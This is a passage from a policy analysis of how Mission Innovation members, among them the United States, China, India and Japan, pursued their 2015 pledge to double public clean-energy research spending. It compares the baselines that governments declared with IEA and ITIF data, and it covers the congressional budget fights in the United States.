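Using later data, ITIF found that Dutch spending rose 54 percent, from $265 million in 2015 to $409 million in 2020. This fits the Dutch claim fairly well. Mission Innovation converts the €100 million baseline to $113 million, a little over two-fifths of ITIF's 2015 total. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because ITIF uses 2022 prices. Doubling about half of the budget and holding the rest steady would raise the total by about half, close to the increase ITIF found.

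The Dutch increase was less stable than Britain's. Spending reached $563 million in 2021 and fell to $365 million in 2022. A few large demonstration grants could cause a swing of that size, but ITIF does not break down the Dutch figures.

### Japan

Of the six, Japan declared the narrowest baseline relative to its whole budget. It counted only research in eight fields from a new national strategy, the National Energy and Environment Innovation Strategy towards 2050 (NESTI 2050). The fields included next-generation batteries, hydrogen, advanced solar and geothermal power, the use of captured carbon dioxide and ultra-light materials, but not nuclear power or wind.

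According to the Government of Japan (2016), Prime Minister Shinzo Abe announced the strategy on 26 November 2015 and again in Paris four days later, the day Mission Innovation launched. In its plan, published by Mission Innovation, Japan promised to direct as much money as possible to the eight fields and to aim to double their budget "even if there are financial constraints".

Japan passed the target by that measure in fiscal 2020 and spent 114.8 billion yen in fiscal 2021, according to Mission Innovation. The government also created a 2 trillion yen Green Innovation Fund to support company research over ten years. Spread evenly, that is 200 billion yen a year, more than four times the baseline.

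Mission Innovation's overview page for Japan lists a different baseline, €222.6 million for fiscal 2013. This is probably a copying error, since Japan is unlikely to have declared its budget in euros and the sum matches Italy's baseline of €222 million.

By the IEA count, Japan's spending rose by $437 million, from $2,874 million to $3,311 million. Mission Innovation attributed 9 percent of the combined fourth-year increase to Japan, which is about $440 million. The two sums are close partly by chance, since they cover different years and use different prices. But they suggest that Japan doubled about a seventh of its clean-energy research budget and kept the rest roughly unchanged, which would explain the gap between the two percentages.

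A change in the Japanese data makes even that uncertain. The IEA's figures include spending by Japan's Environment Ministry only from 2018 onwards, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RDD 2020 Overview* (2020). The ministry spent about $0.4 billion on low-carbon technologies in 2018, nearly as much as the whole rise in ITIF's table.

If ITIF's figures contain the same break, Japan's total barely grew on a like-for-like basis. Japan may then have cut other clean-energy research by about as much as it added to the eight fields, or moved existing projects into them. Some of the money for the eight fields may instead fall outside the IEA count. ITIF does not mention the break, so its 15 percent is best read as an upper estimate of Japan's growth.

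### Norway

Norway's baseline was 1.132 billion kroner a year, or $140 million by Mission Innovation's conversion, and its target for 2020 was 2.265 billion kroner. Both figures covered only funding from the Ministry of Petroleum and Energy, though other ministries might also fund relevant research, according to Mission Innovation's *Norway Plans and Priorities*. The research Norway counted included energy efficiency, renewables, electricity grids, carbon capture and low-carbon transport.

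By 2017 the ministry's spending was more than 60 percent above the baseline. Carbon capture was an important reason, but the regular budgets for energy research had also grown by more than 60 percent. By the end of the first phase the total had roughly tripled. In Mission Innovation's *Norway Investments*, the government attributed the increase mainly to Longship, a full-scale project to capture, transport and store carbon dioxide, and to Hywind Tampen, a floating wind farm then under construction.

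In ITIF's table, Norwegian spending was $300 million in 2015 and $297 million in 2020. Yet one ministry reported about $390 million, almost $100 million more than ITIF's total for the whole country. A narrow baseline could explain a smaller percentage rise in the IEA count, as it does for the Netherlands, but it cannot explain this gap. Currency conversion doesn't resolve the discrepancy either. Purchasing power parity gives fewer dollars for the krone than exchange rates do, because Norwegian prices are high, but it does so in both years and would not make spending that tripled appear flat.

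The most likely explanation is that the two counts treat the big demonstration projects differently. According to a Norwegian statement published by Mission Innovation, the government estimated the cost of Longship at 25 billion kroner when it launched the project in September 2020, which is 22 times the yearly baseline. If the IEA data included much of this money, Norway's recorded spending should have jumped soon afterwards, but ITIF's figures show it rising only to $355 million in 2021 and then falling to $282 million in 2022. Norway may have classed most of Longship as construction in its IEA returns, or spread the cost over many later years. Neither Mission Innovation nor ITIF explains the difference.

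Norway's result therefore depends on whether large plants count as research. The pledge as Norway understood it included demonstration, and Longship fits that description.

### Canada

Canada's definition was the broadest of the six. The natural resources minister, Jim Carr, announced in San Francisco that the country would seek to raise its spending from C$387 million to C$775 million by 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Doubles Government Investment in Clean Energy Research and Development* (2016). The headline stated the doubling as fact, although the deadline was four years away.

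According to Mission Innovation, Canada's baseline included nearly all the federal spending that the country reported to the IEA, except for two categories of nuclear research. It also included fossil-fuel research.

| Fiscal year | Spending reported (C$ million) | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 (baseline) | 387 | – |
| 2015–16 | 479 | +24% |
| 2016–17 | 438 | +13% |
| 2017–18 | 539 | +39% |
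| 2019–20 | 787 | +103% |

Nearly two-thirds of Canada's increase came in the last two years. New money from the 2016 federal budget had begun to reach projects in 2017–18. According to Mission Innovation's *Highlights in 2018*, the government cited the pledge in its 2017 budget and proposed further measures that "will help to meet this commitment". These included C$400 million over five years for Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federally funded body that supports clean-technology companies. Canada finished C$11.8 million above its target, according to Mission Innovation's *Canada Investments*, a margin of 1.5 percent.

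Canada's spending rose by 56 percent by the IEA count, from $583 million to $907 million. That $324 million increase is close to the C$400 million increase Canada reported, which was worth about $300 million at the time. The figures differ mostly in their starting point, since ITIF's figure for 2015 is well above the C$387 million baseline even after allowing for inflation. Provincial spending could explain some of that gap, because the baseline covers only federal money.

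The size of the increase also depends on the starting year. Federal spending had already reached C$479 million in 2015–16, and Canada's increase from that year is 64 percent by its own count. That would be close to ITIF's result if the IEA assigns that fiscal year to 2015. ITIF does not explain how it matched fiscal years to calendar years, or why its total differs from Canada's.

### Chile

Chile started with $4.186 million in 2015 and aimed for $9 million in 2020, according to Mission Innovation. The government reported in Mission Innovation's *Chile Investments* that it had doubled its spending. ITIF's 2023 table shows Chilean spending falling from $13 million to $6 million.

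ITIF had reached the opposite conclusion in January 2022, when it named Chile, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Slovakia as the only four of 34 countries that had doubled their investment (ITIF 2022). The two findings probably come from different data, since the IEA's 2021 edition did not cover Chile, but ITIF did not comment on the reversal when it published the later table.

Chile's spending is small enough for one project to determine whether it doubles. In 2016 the Chilean government funded a centre in the Atacama Desert to develop solar panels that can withstand heat, dust and intense ultraviolet light. A grant for such a centre could double the national total in its first year, and the total could fall by half when the grant ends. Chile's planned increase of $4.8 million was less than 0.1% of the $5.8 billion that Mission Innovation reported for all members.

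### Easy targets or chosen priorities

Narrow baselines made the pledge cheaper to keep. Japan could double its baseline with a little over $0.4 billion a year, while doubling its whole clean-energy research budget would have cost $2.9 billion. The Dutch government had promised its increase two years before Mission Innovation began. ITIF's objection to partial baselines applies to both countries.

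But the Paris text also gave governments reasons to be selective, because it favoured "transformational" technologies and left room for national priorities. Mission Innovation later described its members as having chosen "priority areas" in which to double their spending. Japan followed this approach closely, selecting eight fields, publishing the list and more than doubling their budget. An extra $0.4 billion a year for batteries, hydrogen and the other fields is a real change of direction, even if it is barely visible in a total that includes nuclear power. Norway left other ministries out of both its baseline and its target, so it could not reach the target by adding their budgets later.

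Selective baselines are easiest to defend where the rest of the budget did not shrink. In Britain the rest appears to have grown, so the government did more than move money from one category to another. The Dutch figures suggest that spending on other research stayed roughly level, although the increase is hard to attribute to the pledge because of the earlier commitments. Japan's claim is weaker. If the Environment Ministry accounts for most of the growth in Japan's IEA figures, the eight fields may have gained largely at the expense of other clean-energy research.

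Together, the six increased their spending by 35 percent between 2015 and 2020, from $4.7 billion to $6.3 billion by the IEA's count. Without Britain, the increase was 22 percent. Spending by the other fourteen entries in ITIF's table rose by 25 percent, or by 17 percent without the United States, which accounts for much of the growth. Leaving out Spain and Belgium, which were not members, changes neither percentage. Apart from Britain, the governments that Mission Innovation credited with doubling therefore raised their total research budgets only slightly faster than most of those that missed the target.

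## The United States: a president's pledge and a legislature's budget

The doubling pledge involved more money for the United States than for any other member of Mission Innovation. Halfway through the five years, its new president had dropped the goal, but American spending kept rising. According to ITIF's table, it grew by 36 percent between 2015 and 2020, faster than in Germany, France or Japan. The American increase was $2.4 billion of the $5.7 billion total. Congress voted for that growth, mostly against the wishes of the White House.

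### The baseline and Obama's request

The "more than $5 billion" that the White House cited at the Paris launch covered 11 agencies. Ten weeks later, the White House's *President's Budget Proposal to Advance Mission Innovation* (2016) set the baseline at $6.4 billion for fiscal 2016 (October 2015 to September 2016) and the target at $12.8 billion for fiscal 2021. According to the Department of Energy's *President's 2017 Budget Proposal for DOE Supports Energy Innovation* (2016), the $6.4 billion was the amount Congress had provided for fiscal 2016. The White House gave no reason for the higher baseline. Congress passed the fiscal 2016 budget in December 2015, after the launch, so the $5 billion figure may have described an earlier year.

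The revision made the pledge harder to keep by raising the target from a little over $10 billion to $12.8 billion. The American baseline was broad, covering nuclear power, carbon capture and basic research.

President Obama requested $7.7 billion for fiscal 2017, including $5.85 billion for the Department of Energy, which was 21 percent more than the department's figure for the year before. The White House's *Advancing Clean Energy Research and Development in the President's FY 2017 Budget* (2016) lists $512 million for the National Science Foundation and $348 million for NASA, which was working on aircraft that burn less fuel. The smallest item was $10 million for the housing department, partly to study how builders and tenants could change their habits.

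The administration also proposed a trust for ARPA-E, the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research, with $1.85 billion over five years in "mandatory" funding, which continues without a yearly vote once a law has set it up. Together with the ordinary budget, this would have raised ARPA-E's funding from $291 million to $500 million in the trust's first year. Congress did not create the trust, and ARPA-E received $306 million.

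Congress settled the fiscal 2017 budget in May 2017, seven months into the fiscal year and more than three months after Obama left office. Obama had asked for 22 percent more for ARPA-E and the four offices that run the department's applied energy research combined, and Congress gave them 3 percent more (Ambrose 2017, *Final FY17 Appropriations*).

The change of president does not explain that result, because the bills that Congress drafted in 2016, while Obama was still in office, fell far short of the 15 percent a year that doubling required. Republicans controlled both chambers. The House bills would have cut the five budgets by 4 percent, and the Senate bills would have raised them by 1 percent.

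### One vote a year

A president can promise to seek a doubling, but only Congress can provide the money. Congress sets a total for discretionary spending, the part of the budget that needs a yearly vote, and the leaders of each chamber divide that total among twelve bills. One bill funds both the Department of Energy and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and maintains harbours. A subcommittee in each chamber divides the bill's share among programmes, the two chambers settle their differences, and the president signs or vetoes the result.

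The fiscal 2019 energy and water bill allocated $44.6 billion, according to ITIF's *Senate Appropriations* (2019). The Department of Energy got $35.7 billion, but only about $7.3 billion of that supported energy innovation. The rest of the department's money went to nuclear weapons, the clean-up of old weapons sites and other science.

This procedure does not bind later budgets to a five-year promise, so supporters of the pledge had to win a large increase five times in a row, each time in competition with everything else in the bill.

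They also had to work under the Budget Control Act of 2011, which capped total discretionary spending and provided for automatic cuts, known as sequestration. In October 2016, Matt Hourihan, who followed research budgets at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told a panel that recent budgets and the expected cuts did not bode well for doubling. Another speaker, Catrina Rorke of the R Street Institute, said conservatives would want to discuss energy subsidies and regulation before supporting the plan. ITIF's *Mission Innovation One Year After Paris* (2016) concluded that the country was "not yet on track".

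The caps explain some of the later changes in energy research funding. The largest increase, 14 percent, came in fiscal 2018. Cunliff (2018) pointed out in *Department of Energy RD&D Appropriations, Fiscal Year 2019* that this increase followed a budget deal that had lifted the caps for two years. In fiscal 2021, when a later deal held growth in non-defence spending to 1 percent, energy research funding also grew by about 1 percent.

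Fiscal 2020 does not fit the pattern, because the deal allowed 4 percent growth overall and Congress gave energy research 11 percent. The caps made doubling difficult, but energy research made up only 1.2 percent of non-defence discretionary spending, so Congress could have paid for much larger increases with small cuts elsewhere if it had made them a priority.

### Requests and votes, 2017 to 2021

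The table covers energy research at the Department of Energy. The $6.4 billion baseline also included other agencies, but it counted only research that the White House classed as clean. The government stopped reporting its progress against that baseline, so the department's budget is the best available guide. The fiscal 2017 figures were added up from Ambrose's, and the later ones come from ITIF's budget briefings or were calculated from percentages in them. The figures for the fiscal 2018 request come from leaked plans that Ambrose reported shortly before the request was released.

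| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress voted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Obama) | $5.1 billion for ARPA-E and four applied offices (+22%) | $4.3 billion for the same five (+3%) |
| 2018 (Trump) | about $1.6 billion for the three largest applied offices (−57%, leaked plan) | about $7.0 billion for all energy RD&D (+14%) |
| 2019 (Trump) | about $4.2 billion (−40%) | $7.3 billion (+5%) |
| 2020 (Trump) | $3.9 billion (−48%) | $8.0 billion (+11%) |
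| 2021 (Trump) | $3.0 billion for applied programmes only (−44%) | $8.1 billion for all energy RD&D (+1%) |

Congress never approved the 15 percent annual increase that doubling required. ITIF's *Energizing Innovation* puts the department's growth at 40 percent over four years. If spending on clean-energy research at all twelve agencies had grown as much, it would have risen from the $6.4 billion baseline to about $9 billion in fiscal 2021, still $3.8 billion below the target.

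The votes also offer a rough check on ITIF's figure of 36 percent, which is uncertain because the United States had stopped reporting to the IEA. The increases for fiscal 2017 to 2020 compound to about 37 percent, or 26 percent after adjusting for 2 percent annual inflation. ITIF's figure is adjusted for inflation, so it may be somewhat high, although it also includes any growth between 2015 and 2016. Either way, the increase was substantial in dollars but modest for an economy of that size. In 2020 the United States spent 0.048 percent of GDP on clean-energy research, ranking 14th of the 20 entries in ITIF's table.

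Trump's four budget requests would have taken spending far below the baseline, and all of them proposed abolishing ARPA-E. The fiscal 2020 request would have cut the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy by 86 percent, according to ITIF's *Trump Budget Shortchanges Energy Innovation* (2019). A year later the administration proposed cutting the Department of Energy's energy programmes from $7.5 billion to $3.6 billion and raising the budget for nuclear weapons and related security work by 18 percent to $19.8 billion, according to the department's *Appropriation Summary* (2020). The energy figures include some spending that isn't research.

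### Why Congress refused the cuts

The administration argued that government should pay for early-stage research and leave the later stages to companies. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed, writing that the results of early-stage research would not reach the energy system on their own (quoted in ITIF's *Federal Energy RD&D*, 2018). It gave the example of electric utilities, which are reluctant to test new equipment on networks that serve paying customers and have small research budgets because regulators hold down their costs.

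House appropriators at first sided with the White House. They began a gradual shift towards early-stage research, and the House sought to close ARPA-E. In 2018 the House changed its position on both, though it still proposed a smaller budget for ARPA-E. That June the full House passed its bill by 235 votes to 179, and the Senate committee approved its own by 30 to 1.

The most important supporter was probably Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee who chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes the energy and water bill. In May 2017 he and five other Republican senators wrote to Trump asking him to maintain the department's research programmes. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who chaired the Senate energy committee, also signed the letter. The senior Democrat on Alexander's subcommittee, Dianne Feinstein, also wanted higher spending. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, later worked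 with Murkowski on legislation to expand the research programmes.

These senators had different reasons for agreeing. Republicans who disliked regulation and carbon taxes could support research as a climate policy. Mitch McConnell, then the Senate's Republican leader, said in 2019 that the way to address climate change was "through technology and innovation". Local interests may have helped too, since the Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Alexander's home state.

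Congress also spread the money across rival technologies. In fiscal 2017 it cut solar research by 14 percent and raised funding to license small nuclear reactors by 52 percent. The following year, the House proposed more money for fossil fuels and nuclear power and less for renewables and efficiency. Democrats complained about the balance but acknowledged that the bill reflected some priorities of both parties. A pledge that counted only wind and solar power would have had less support in that Congress.

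ITIF wrote that Mission Innovation gave members of Congress who vote on budgets "additional impetus". But Alexander first called for a five-year doubling of applied energy research in 2008, seven years before the pledge was made in Paris. He repeated the call in April 2019 as a "New Manhattan Project for Clean Energy".

By early 2020 the president's budget requests had little influence on Congress. Mike Enzi, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, said he would not hold a hearing on the latest one because "Congress doesn't pay attention to the president's budget exercise," as quoted in ITIF's *Trump Budget Would Slam the Brakes on Energy Innovation* (2020).

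### A member that stopped reporting

By May 2018 the Trump administration had officially withdrawn the American funding pledge, according to ITIF, but it had not left Mission Innovation. The United States kept a seat on the Steering Committee and took part in all eight Innovation Challenges. In September 2017 it hosted an international carbon capture workshop in Houston.

The United States largely stopped supplying spending figures, however. Zhang and colleagues described reporting by Mission Innovation's members, "including by the United States", as sporadic. Mission Innovation's page on the United States links to American reports for 2017 and 2018 but none for later years. It has no investment figures, unlike other members' pages, only a statement that the country remains committed to "prudent investment in early-stage R&D".

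The missing figures lowered the Secretariat's collective total and made comparisons between countries less reliable. Mission Innovation's *MI Impact Review* (2019) credited China with the largest increase "of reporting members", a qualification readers could easily miss.

Other governments usually had an incentive to publish good news. The Trump administration may have seen less benefit in publicising its spending increases, because it had tried to prevent them and they counted towards a goal it had abandoned. The pledge relied mainly on public comparison to put pressure on governments, and the administration avoided that comparison even though its spending had risen.

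### Large sums after the deadline

In December 2020 Congress passed the Energy Act of 2020, its first major overhaul of the department's research programmes since 2007. The work began with a 2015 bill by Murkowski and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state. That bill died when the House adjourned before voting on the final text. The 2020 act authorised new programmes, including six commercial-scale demonstrations of carbon capture. An authorisation permits spending and often includes a suggested amount, but Congress must still appropriate the money.

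President Biden took office a month later and returned the United States to an active role. His climate envoy, John Kerry, spoke for the country when Mission Innovation launched its second phase in June 2021, and an American official later chaired the Steering Committee. In his first budget, Biden requested 27 percent more for the department's energy research in fiscal 2022, as part of a plan to quadruple clean-energy research across the government in four years.

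The largest new sums went to demonstration plants. Congress created the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations in 2021 and had given it more than $26.7 billion by the end of Biden's term, according to Hart and Hippold in *Trump's Energy Innovation Retreat Is a Win for China, Loss for Climate*. That was more than three times the department's entire energy research budget for fiscal 2021. In 2022 the government counted $21.9 billion of the office's money towards a new international pledge on demonstration.

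This money came too late for the doubling pledge, and little of it appears in the spending data. ITIF's table shows American spending slightly lower in 2022 than in 2020, at about $9.2 billion adjusted for inflation. The office released its awards in phases as projects advanced, so the large appropriation led to little spending at first.

### Trump's second term

When Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, only about 3 percent of the office's budget had reached developers, according to Hart and Hippold. In May 2025 the Department of Energy cancelled $3.7 billion in awards for industrial projects, including cement, steel, glass and chemical plants. The administration proposed cancelling another $15 billion in its fiscal 2026 budget request. Together the two sums equal about 70 percent of what Congress had provided. A reported 77 percent of the office's staff chose to leave within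 a few months.

Hart and Hippold, who work at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, opposed the cancellations. They conceded that the office had approved some poorly designed projects and might have rushed some decisions. But they argued that paying in phases gave the department time to improve or drop weak projects one by one, and that the department had offered no substantial evidence for cancelling so many. The administration still kept a demonstration programme for advanced nuclear reactors and announced plans to build plants on government sites.

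Trump asked for cuts in his first term, but Congress voted for increases. During his second term, his administration cancelled projects that Congress had already funded. Congress's yearly budget vote was therefore no longer enough to protect a project, especially one that needed several years of payments.

The American Institute of Physics' news service, which published Ambrose's figures, reported that the latest federal spending decisions awaited the lame-duck session after the 2026 midterm elections, when the outgoing Congress meets before the new members take their seats. Decisions on White House control over science grants awaited the same session.

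On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations. The list in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) includes the UN climate convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Renewable Energy Agency. Mission Innovation is not on the list. Nor is the IEA, as Axios' *Trump withdraws from global groups on climate and more in sweeping move* noted. The United States could still leave either one, because the order describes the president's review of other bodies as "ongoing".

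In August 2026 Mission Innovation still had a page listing the United States as a member. It named Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, as the country's minister and an Energy Department official as vice chair of the Steering Committee, so someone had updated it since the change of government. The page also listed the United States as co-leader of the group's programmes on clean hydrogen, zero-emission shipping and carbon dioxide removal. Hart and Hippold name shipping and carbon dioxide removal among the fields where the loss of American investment will matter most.

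## China, India and other members whose spending was hard to check

China sent yearly spending totals to the Mission Innovation Secretariat, and by its own count it added more money than any other reporting member, but outsiders had little to check those totals against. Spending by India, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Mexico was similarly hard to check, though the sums were much smaller. The United States stopped reporting its spending, but outsiders could still follow it through the votes of Congress.

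### China's reported spending

China promised to raise its spending from 25 billion yuan in 2015 to 50 billion in 2020. Mission Innovation's *Country Highlights* (2019) gives its spending by technology, in billions of yuan:

| Category | 2015 (baseline) | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 9.14 | 14.00 | 16.80 |
| Renewables | 5.28 | 8.10 | 9.72 |
| Nuclear | 3.64 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| Grids and storage | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.84 |
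| Energy efficiency | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Hydrogen and fuel cells | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Other | 3.12 | 4.19 | 5.03 |
| Total | 25.00 | 35.00 | 42.00 |

China's spending barely changed in 2016, when it reported 25.5 billion yuan, and then rose by 37 percent in 2017 and 20 percent in 2018. Growth of 9 percent a year after 2018 would have met the target on time.

According to Mission Innovation, China's spending increase over its baseline shrank from $2.6 billion in 2018 to about $2 billion in the fourth year, though this was still almost 40 percent of the increase for all reporting members. That implies China reported total spending of only 38 or 39 billion yuan. To reach 50 billion yuan in 2020, it would have had to raise spending by about 30 percent in one year.

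China most likely missed the target. The fourth year is the last for which its total can be worked out, and Mission Innovation left China off all three of its lists of governments that had doubled their spending.

The Chinese government described its record more favourably. In Mission Innovation's *Highlights in 2019*, it said its investment had gradually increased since 2016 and that it was still pursuing the "Doubling Plan". In another account published by Mission Innovation, it put its 2018 spending at $6.3 billion, "ranking first among member states for three consecutive years". That ranking is correct only if the United States is excluded, since China reported about $3.9 billion in the first of those years and the American baseline was $6.4 billion.

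The 2018 breakdown is also suspect, because every figure in it is 1.2 times the 2017 figure, allowing for rounding. Seven fields of research are unlikely to have all grown by exactly a fifth in the same year. Someone probably scaled up the 2017 figures, in which case the 2018 total may be an estimate too. Mission Innovation reported that carbon capture and cleaner fossil fuels took about 40 percent of China's spending in 2018, but this only repeats the 2017 share.

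China reported all of that money as coal research and none as carbon capture. But its own definition of clean coal, published by Mission Innovation, includes carbon capture, so it probably didn't separate the two. ITIF's estimate that $1.2 billion of China's increase went to fossil-fuel research other than carbon capture may therefore be somewhat high.

Readers also cannot reconstruct China's total from its individual programmes. China gave sums for two of them in its 2019 report: 1.5 billion yuan for 120 smart-grid projects and 0.5 billion for 31 projects on renewables and hydrogen. Together these were about 2 percent of the 102.5 billion yuan China reported for 2016 to 2018.

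### A count from national statistics

The IEA database leaves out China and India, so Zhang and colleagues, based mainly at Tufts University, built a dataset for 2000 to 2018 that included them. They used the IEA's figures where those existed and national sources for the other large economies. For China, they used the country's science and technology yearbook and renewable-energy data from Bloomberg New Energy Finance. For India, they used the budget documents and annual reports of the ministries that fund energy research. They also used Mission Innovation's country reports as a supplement.

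They then sorted the spending into nine categories, converted it into 2018 dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP), and listed research by state-owned companies separately. The Chinese figures still show money actually spent, while the Indian ones show budgets, and neither includes demonstration plants, which the IEA figures do.

The dataset supports China's claim that its spending grew. Government spending on energy research reached $5 billion in 2018, more than three times the 2009 level, and spending on clean-energy research rose steadily after China joined Mission Innovation. But China spent the money on different things than it had told the Secretariat.

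| China in 2018 | Reported to Mission Innovation | Zhang and colleagues, government only |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $6.3 billion (exchange rates) | $5 billion (PPP) |
| Renewables | 23% | more than a third |
| Fossil fuels and nuclear power together | 51% | 7% |
| Nuclear power alone | $726 million | $85 million |

The gap between the totals is larger than it looks. A yuan converts into more dollars at PPP than at exchange rates, so China's reported total would be well above $6.3 billion if it were converted at PPP, as the $5 billion was.

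Some of the missing coal and nuclear money may be in the dataset's "unallocated" category, which for China includes petroleum, coking and the processing of nuclear fuel. But that category holds only about $2.6 billion for all governments combined, while China reported about $2.9 billion more in coal and nuclear research than the dataset records, even before adjustment to PPP.

A more likely explanation is that China's report included research by state-owned companies. The Paris pledge covered "state-directed" investment, and China repeated the phrase in its own plan. The two counts differ most on coal and nuclear power, where state-owned companies do much of the research. Neither China nor Zhang and colleagues confirm this explanation, and demonstration spending could account for part of the difference. If the explanation is right, some of China's progress came from company research budgets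 rather than the state budget.

### Research by state-owned companies

Zhang and colleagues traced $17 billion of research spending in 2015 to state-owned energy companies. Fossil fuels received $9.8 billion of it, and the companies did not break down most of the rest. Including this spending in the world total for public energy research raises the fossil-fuel share to 29 percent. It also makes China the largest public funder and India the third largest.

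China's big coal and power groups favoured fossil fuels because they had plants, mines and expertise to protect. Coal still generated 64 percent of the country's electricity in 2019. The Chinese government could fund solar research through its ministries while its companies spent heavily on improving coal plants.

Zhang and colleagues warn that some companies may overstate their spending when their government presses them to do more research. But the company totals may also be too low, because the companies outside Russia generally do not disclose what they spend on demonstration projects.

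A pledge that excludes state-owned companies misses a lot of money that governments can influence. These companies spent $9.8 billion on fossil-fuel research in 2015, not far below the $12 billion that all governments spent on clean energy, excluding nuclear power, in 2018. Zhang and colleagues argued that redirecting company research could speed up the move away from fossil fuels, and pointed to PetroChina, which had announced plans to invest in geothermal, wind, solar and hydrogen. But including the companies in a pledge would mean relying on figures that almost nobody audits.

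### India

According to Mission Innovation, India declared a baseline of 4.7 billion rupees ($72 million) for 2014–15 and a target of 9.67 billion rupees ($145 million) for 2019–20. India reported spending $57.8 million, $83.7 million and $109.1 million in its first three years. The first figure was a fifth below the baseline and the third was about half above it, so India still needed to raise spending by a third to reach its target.

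The Indian government made larger claims. According to Zhang and colleagues, India reported to Mission Innovation that its clean-energy research spending doubled between 2014 and 2018, to $110 million. That is well short of double the $72 million baseline, but nearly double the first year's $57.8 million. In Mission Innovation's *Highlights in 2020*, India wrote that its investment had "exponentially hiked" over five years, but its published figures rose by about $26 million in one year and $25 million in the next, which is closer to linear growth. The IEA's *Clean energy transitions Accelerating innovation beyond 2020 Focus on India* called the country's efforts to double its spending "commendable", but India is not on Mission Innovation's lists of governments that succeeded.

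India's totals leave out much of its research effort because they cover only the direct costs of projects and part of the overheads, not the salaries of permanent scientists at public institutions. This makes India's spending look smaller relative to that of members that counted salaries, but it affects India's growth rate only if salaries and project costs grew at different rates.

In the same report, India listed three calls for research proposals: $250 million over three years for energy-storage materials, the same for hydrogen, and $400 million over five years for four research platforms. Spread evenly, they would cost nearly $250 million a year, more than twice the total India reported for all its clean-energy research. Someone may have written dollars where the sums were in rupees. Mission Innovation published members' submissions as it received them, so such errors could enter the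 official record.

Nuclear power affects India's total far more than any of this. Zhang and colleagues put the government's nuclear research budget at $2.6 billion in 2018, the largest in the world. That figure is at purchasing power parity, which for India gives about 3.2 times as many dollars as exchange rates do, judging by their two conversions of the spending India reported to Mission Innovation. At exchange rates the nuclear budget would be about $800 million, still seven times the $109 million in clean-energy spending that India reported. India gave the Secretariat no breakdown by technology, but that total cannot have included the nuclear programme.

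The Indian government wants to build reactors from domestic materials and run some of them on thorium, so that it depends less on imported fuel. Zhang and colleagues caution that its nuclear budget probably includes administrative costs as well as research. Even so, leaving nuclear power out made India's pledge much cheaper. India had to add about $73 million a year to double its declared baseline, and counting nuclear power would have added several hundred million to that. In the same dataset, India's nuclear budget grew by only about a fifth between 2009 and 2018.

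### Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Indonesia and Mexico

Saudi Arabia set out to double its spending from $75 million in 2015 to $150 million in 2021, according to Mission Innovation's *Saudi Arabia*. Mission Innovation said the baseline consisted of research by universities and state-owned companies, and that the country's definition of clean energy included pumping carbon dioxide into oil fields to extract more oil. By May 2019 Saudi Arabia had reported one year of spending, $90 million, and Mission Innovation described it as on track to double. The 20 percent rise was faster than the 12 percent a year needed to double in six years, but one year of spending is weak evidence that the country was on track.

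The United Arab Emirates started from $10 million in 2015 and set a target of $34.1 million for 2021, according to Mission Innovation's *United Arab Emirates*. The target was more than triple the starting figure, while the pledge asked only for double. The government later wrote in its entry in Mission Innovation's *Investments* that it had increased its investment during the first phase, but it did not give a sum. The same entry describes a plan to raise carbon dioxide capture from 800,000 tonnes a year to as much as 5 million. That target is for operating plants and does not show how much the country spent on research.

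Indonesia reported that its spending rose from $16.7 million to $30.4 million in its first year, most of the way to doubling. In San Francisco, its energy minister had announced a ninefold increase, which would have meant about $150 million a year. The 2019 country reports contain no later Indonesian figure, and Indonesia was no longer a member when the second phase began in June 2021.

By its own figures, Mexico passed the target in its first year, but Mission Innovation's later lists of governments that had doubled their spending do not include it. Mexico reported that spending rose from a baseline of 361 million pesos ($18.8 million) to 1,104 million in the first year, then fell to 946 million in the second. More than 200 million pesos in each of those two years came from an "unallocated" row that was empty in the baseline. Without that row, second-year spending was almost exactly double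 the baseline.

Mexico reported that its spending on clean-energy research had risen, but Zhang and colleagues found that it had fallen. In their dataset, spending by the Mexican government and its state companies dropped from $309 million in 2014 to $152 million in 2017. They attribute the drop to a change in how Mexico calculated payments into its research funds. Until 2015 the funds received 0.65 percent of the value of the oil and gas extracted each year. After that they received 0.65 percent of the oil revenue forecast in the government's budget. Mexico's clean-energy research thus depended heavily on oil income, over which the pledge had little influence.

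Fossil fuels still received 52 percent of Mexico's public energy research spending in 2017, counting spending by state companies. ITIF's *Global Energy Innovation Index* (2019) lists Mexico and China among six countries that spent at least a sixth of their public energy research money on conventional fossil-fuel technology. Mexico left Mission Innovation before its second phase, and ITIF described it in 2023 as an observer.

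### First-time reporting

Outsiders would have known even less without the pledge. Mission Innovation wrote in 2021 that several members had shared data on their research funding for the first time in an international initiative of this kind. Some of the information was already public in national documents, including India's budgets, but the members' reports put declared totals from many governments in one place. They also showed how much of China's "clean" research was on coal, and Zhang and colleagues drew on them for their own dataset.

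The pledge also led the IEA to help Brazil, India and China design better ways of reporting research spending. India signed an agreement with the agency, and India's science ministry worked with it on a template for tracking public and private spending on clean-energy research.

China, India and Saudi Arabia all sent figures to the Secretariat. ITIF wrote that the three had not reported during either phase, but that is true only of the IEA database.

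The improvement was limited. ITIF found no IEA figures for Brazil after 2020, and China and India were still missing from the agency's database in 2026. After the pledge's five years had ended, Zhang and colleagues called data collection on energy research "maddeningly partial, opaque, and haphazard".

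## Whether the pledge raised spending

Mission Innovation's members as a group missed their target of doubling clean-energy research spending, by both the Secretariat's count and the IEA's. The pledge may still have raised spending, because members might have spent even less without it. In ITIF's table, their spending rose by 27 percent between 2015 and 2020. If it would have risen by 15 percent anyway, for example, the pledge added 12 percentage points. The pledge added more than the full 27 points if budgets would otherwise have kept falling, as they had before Paris.

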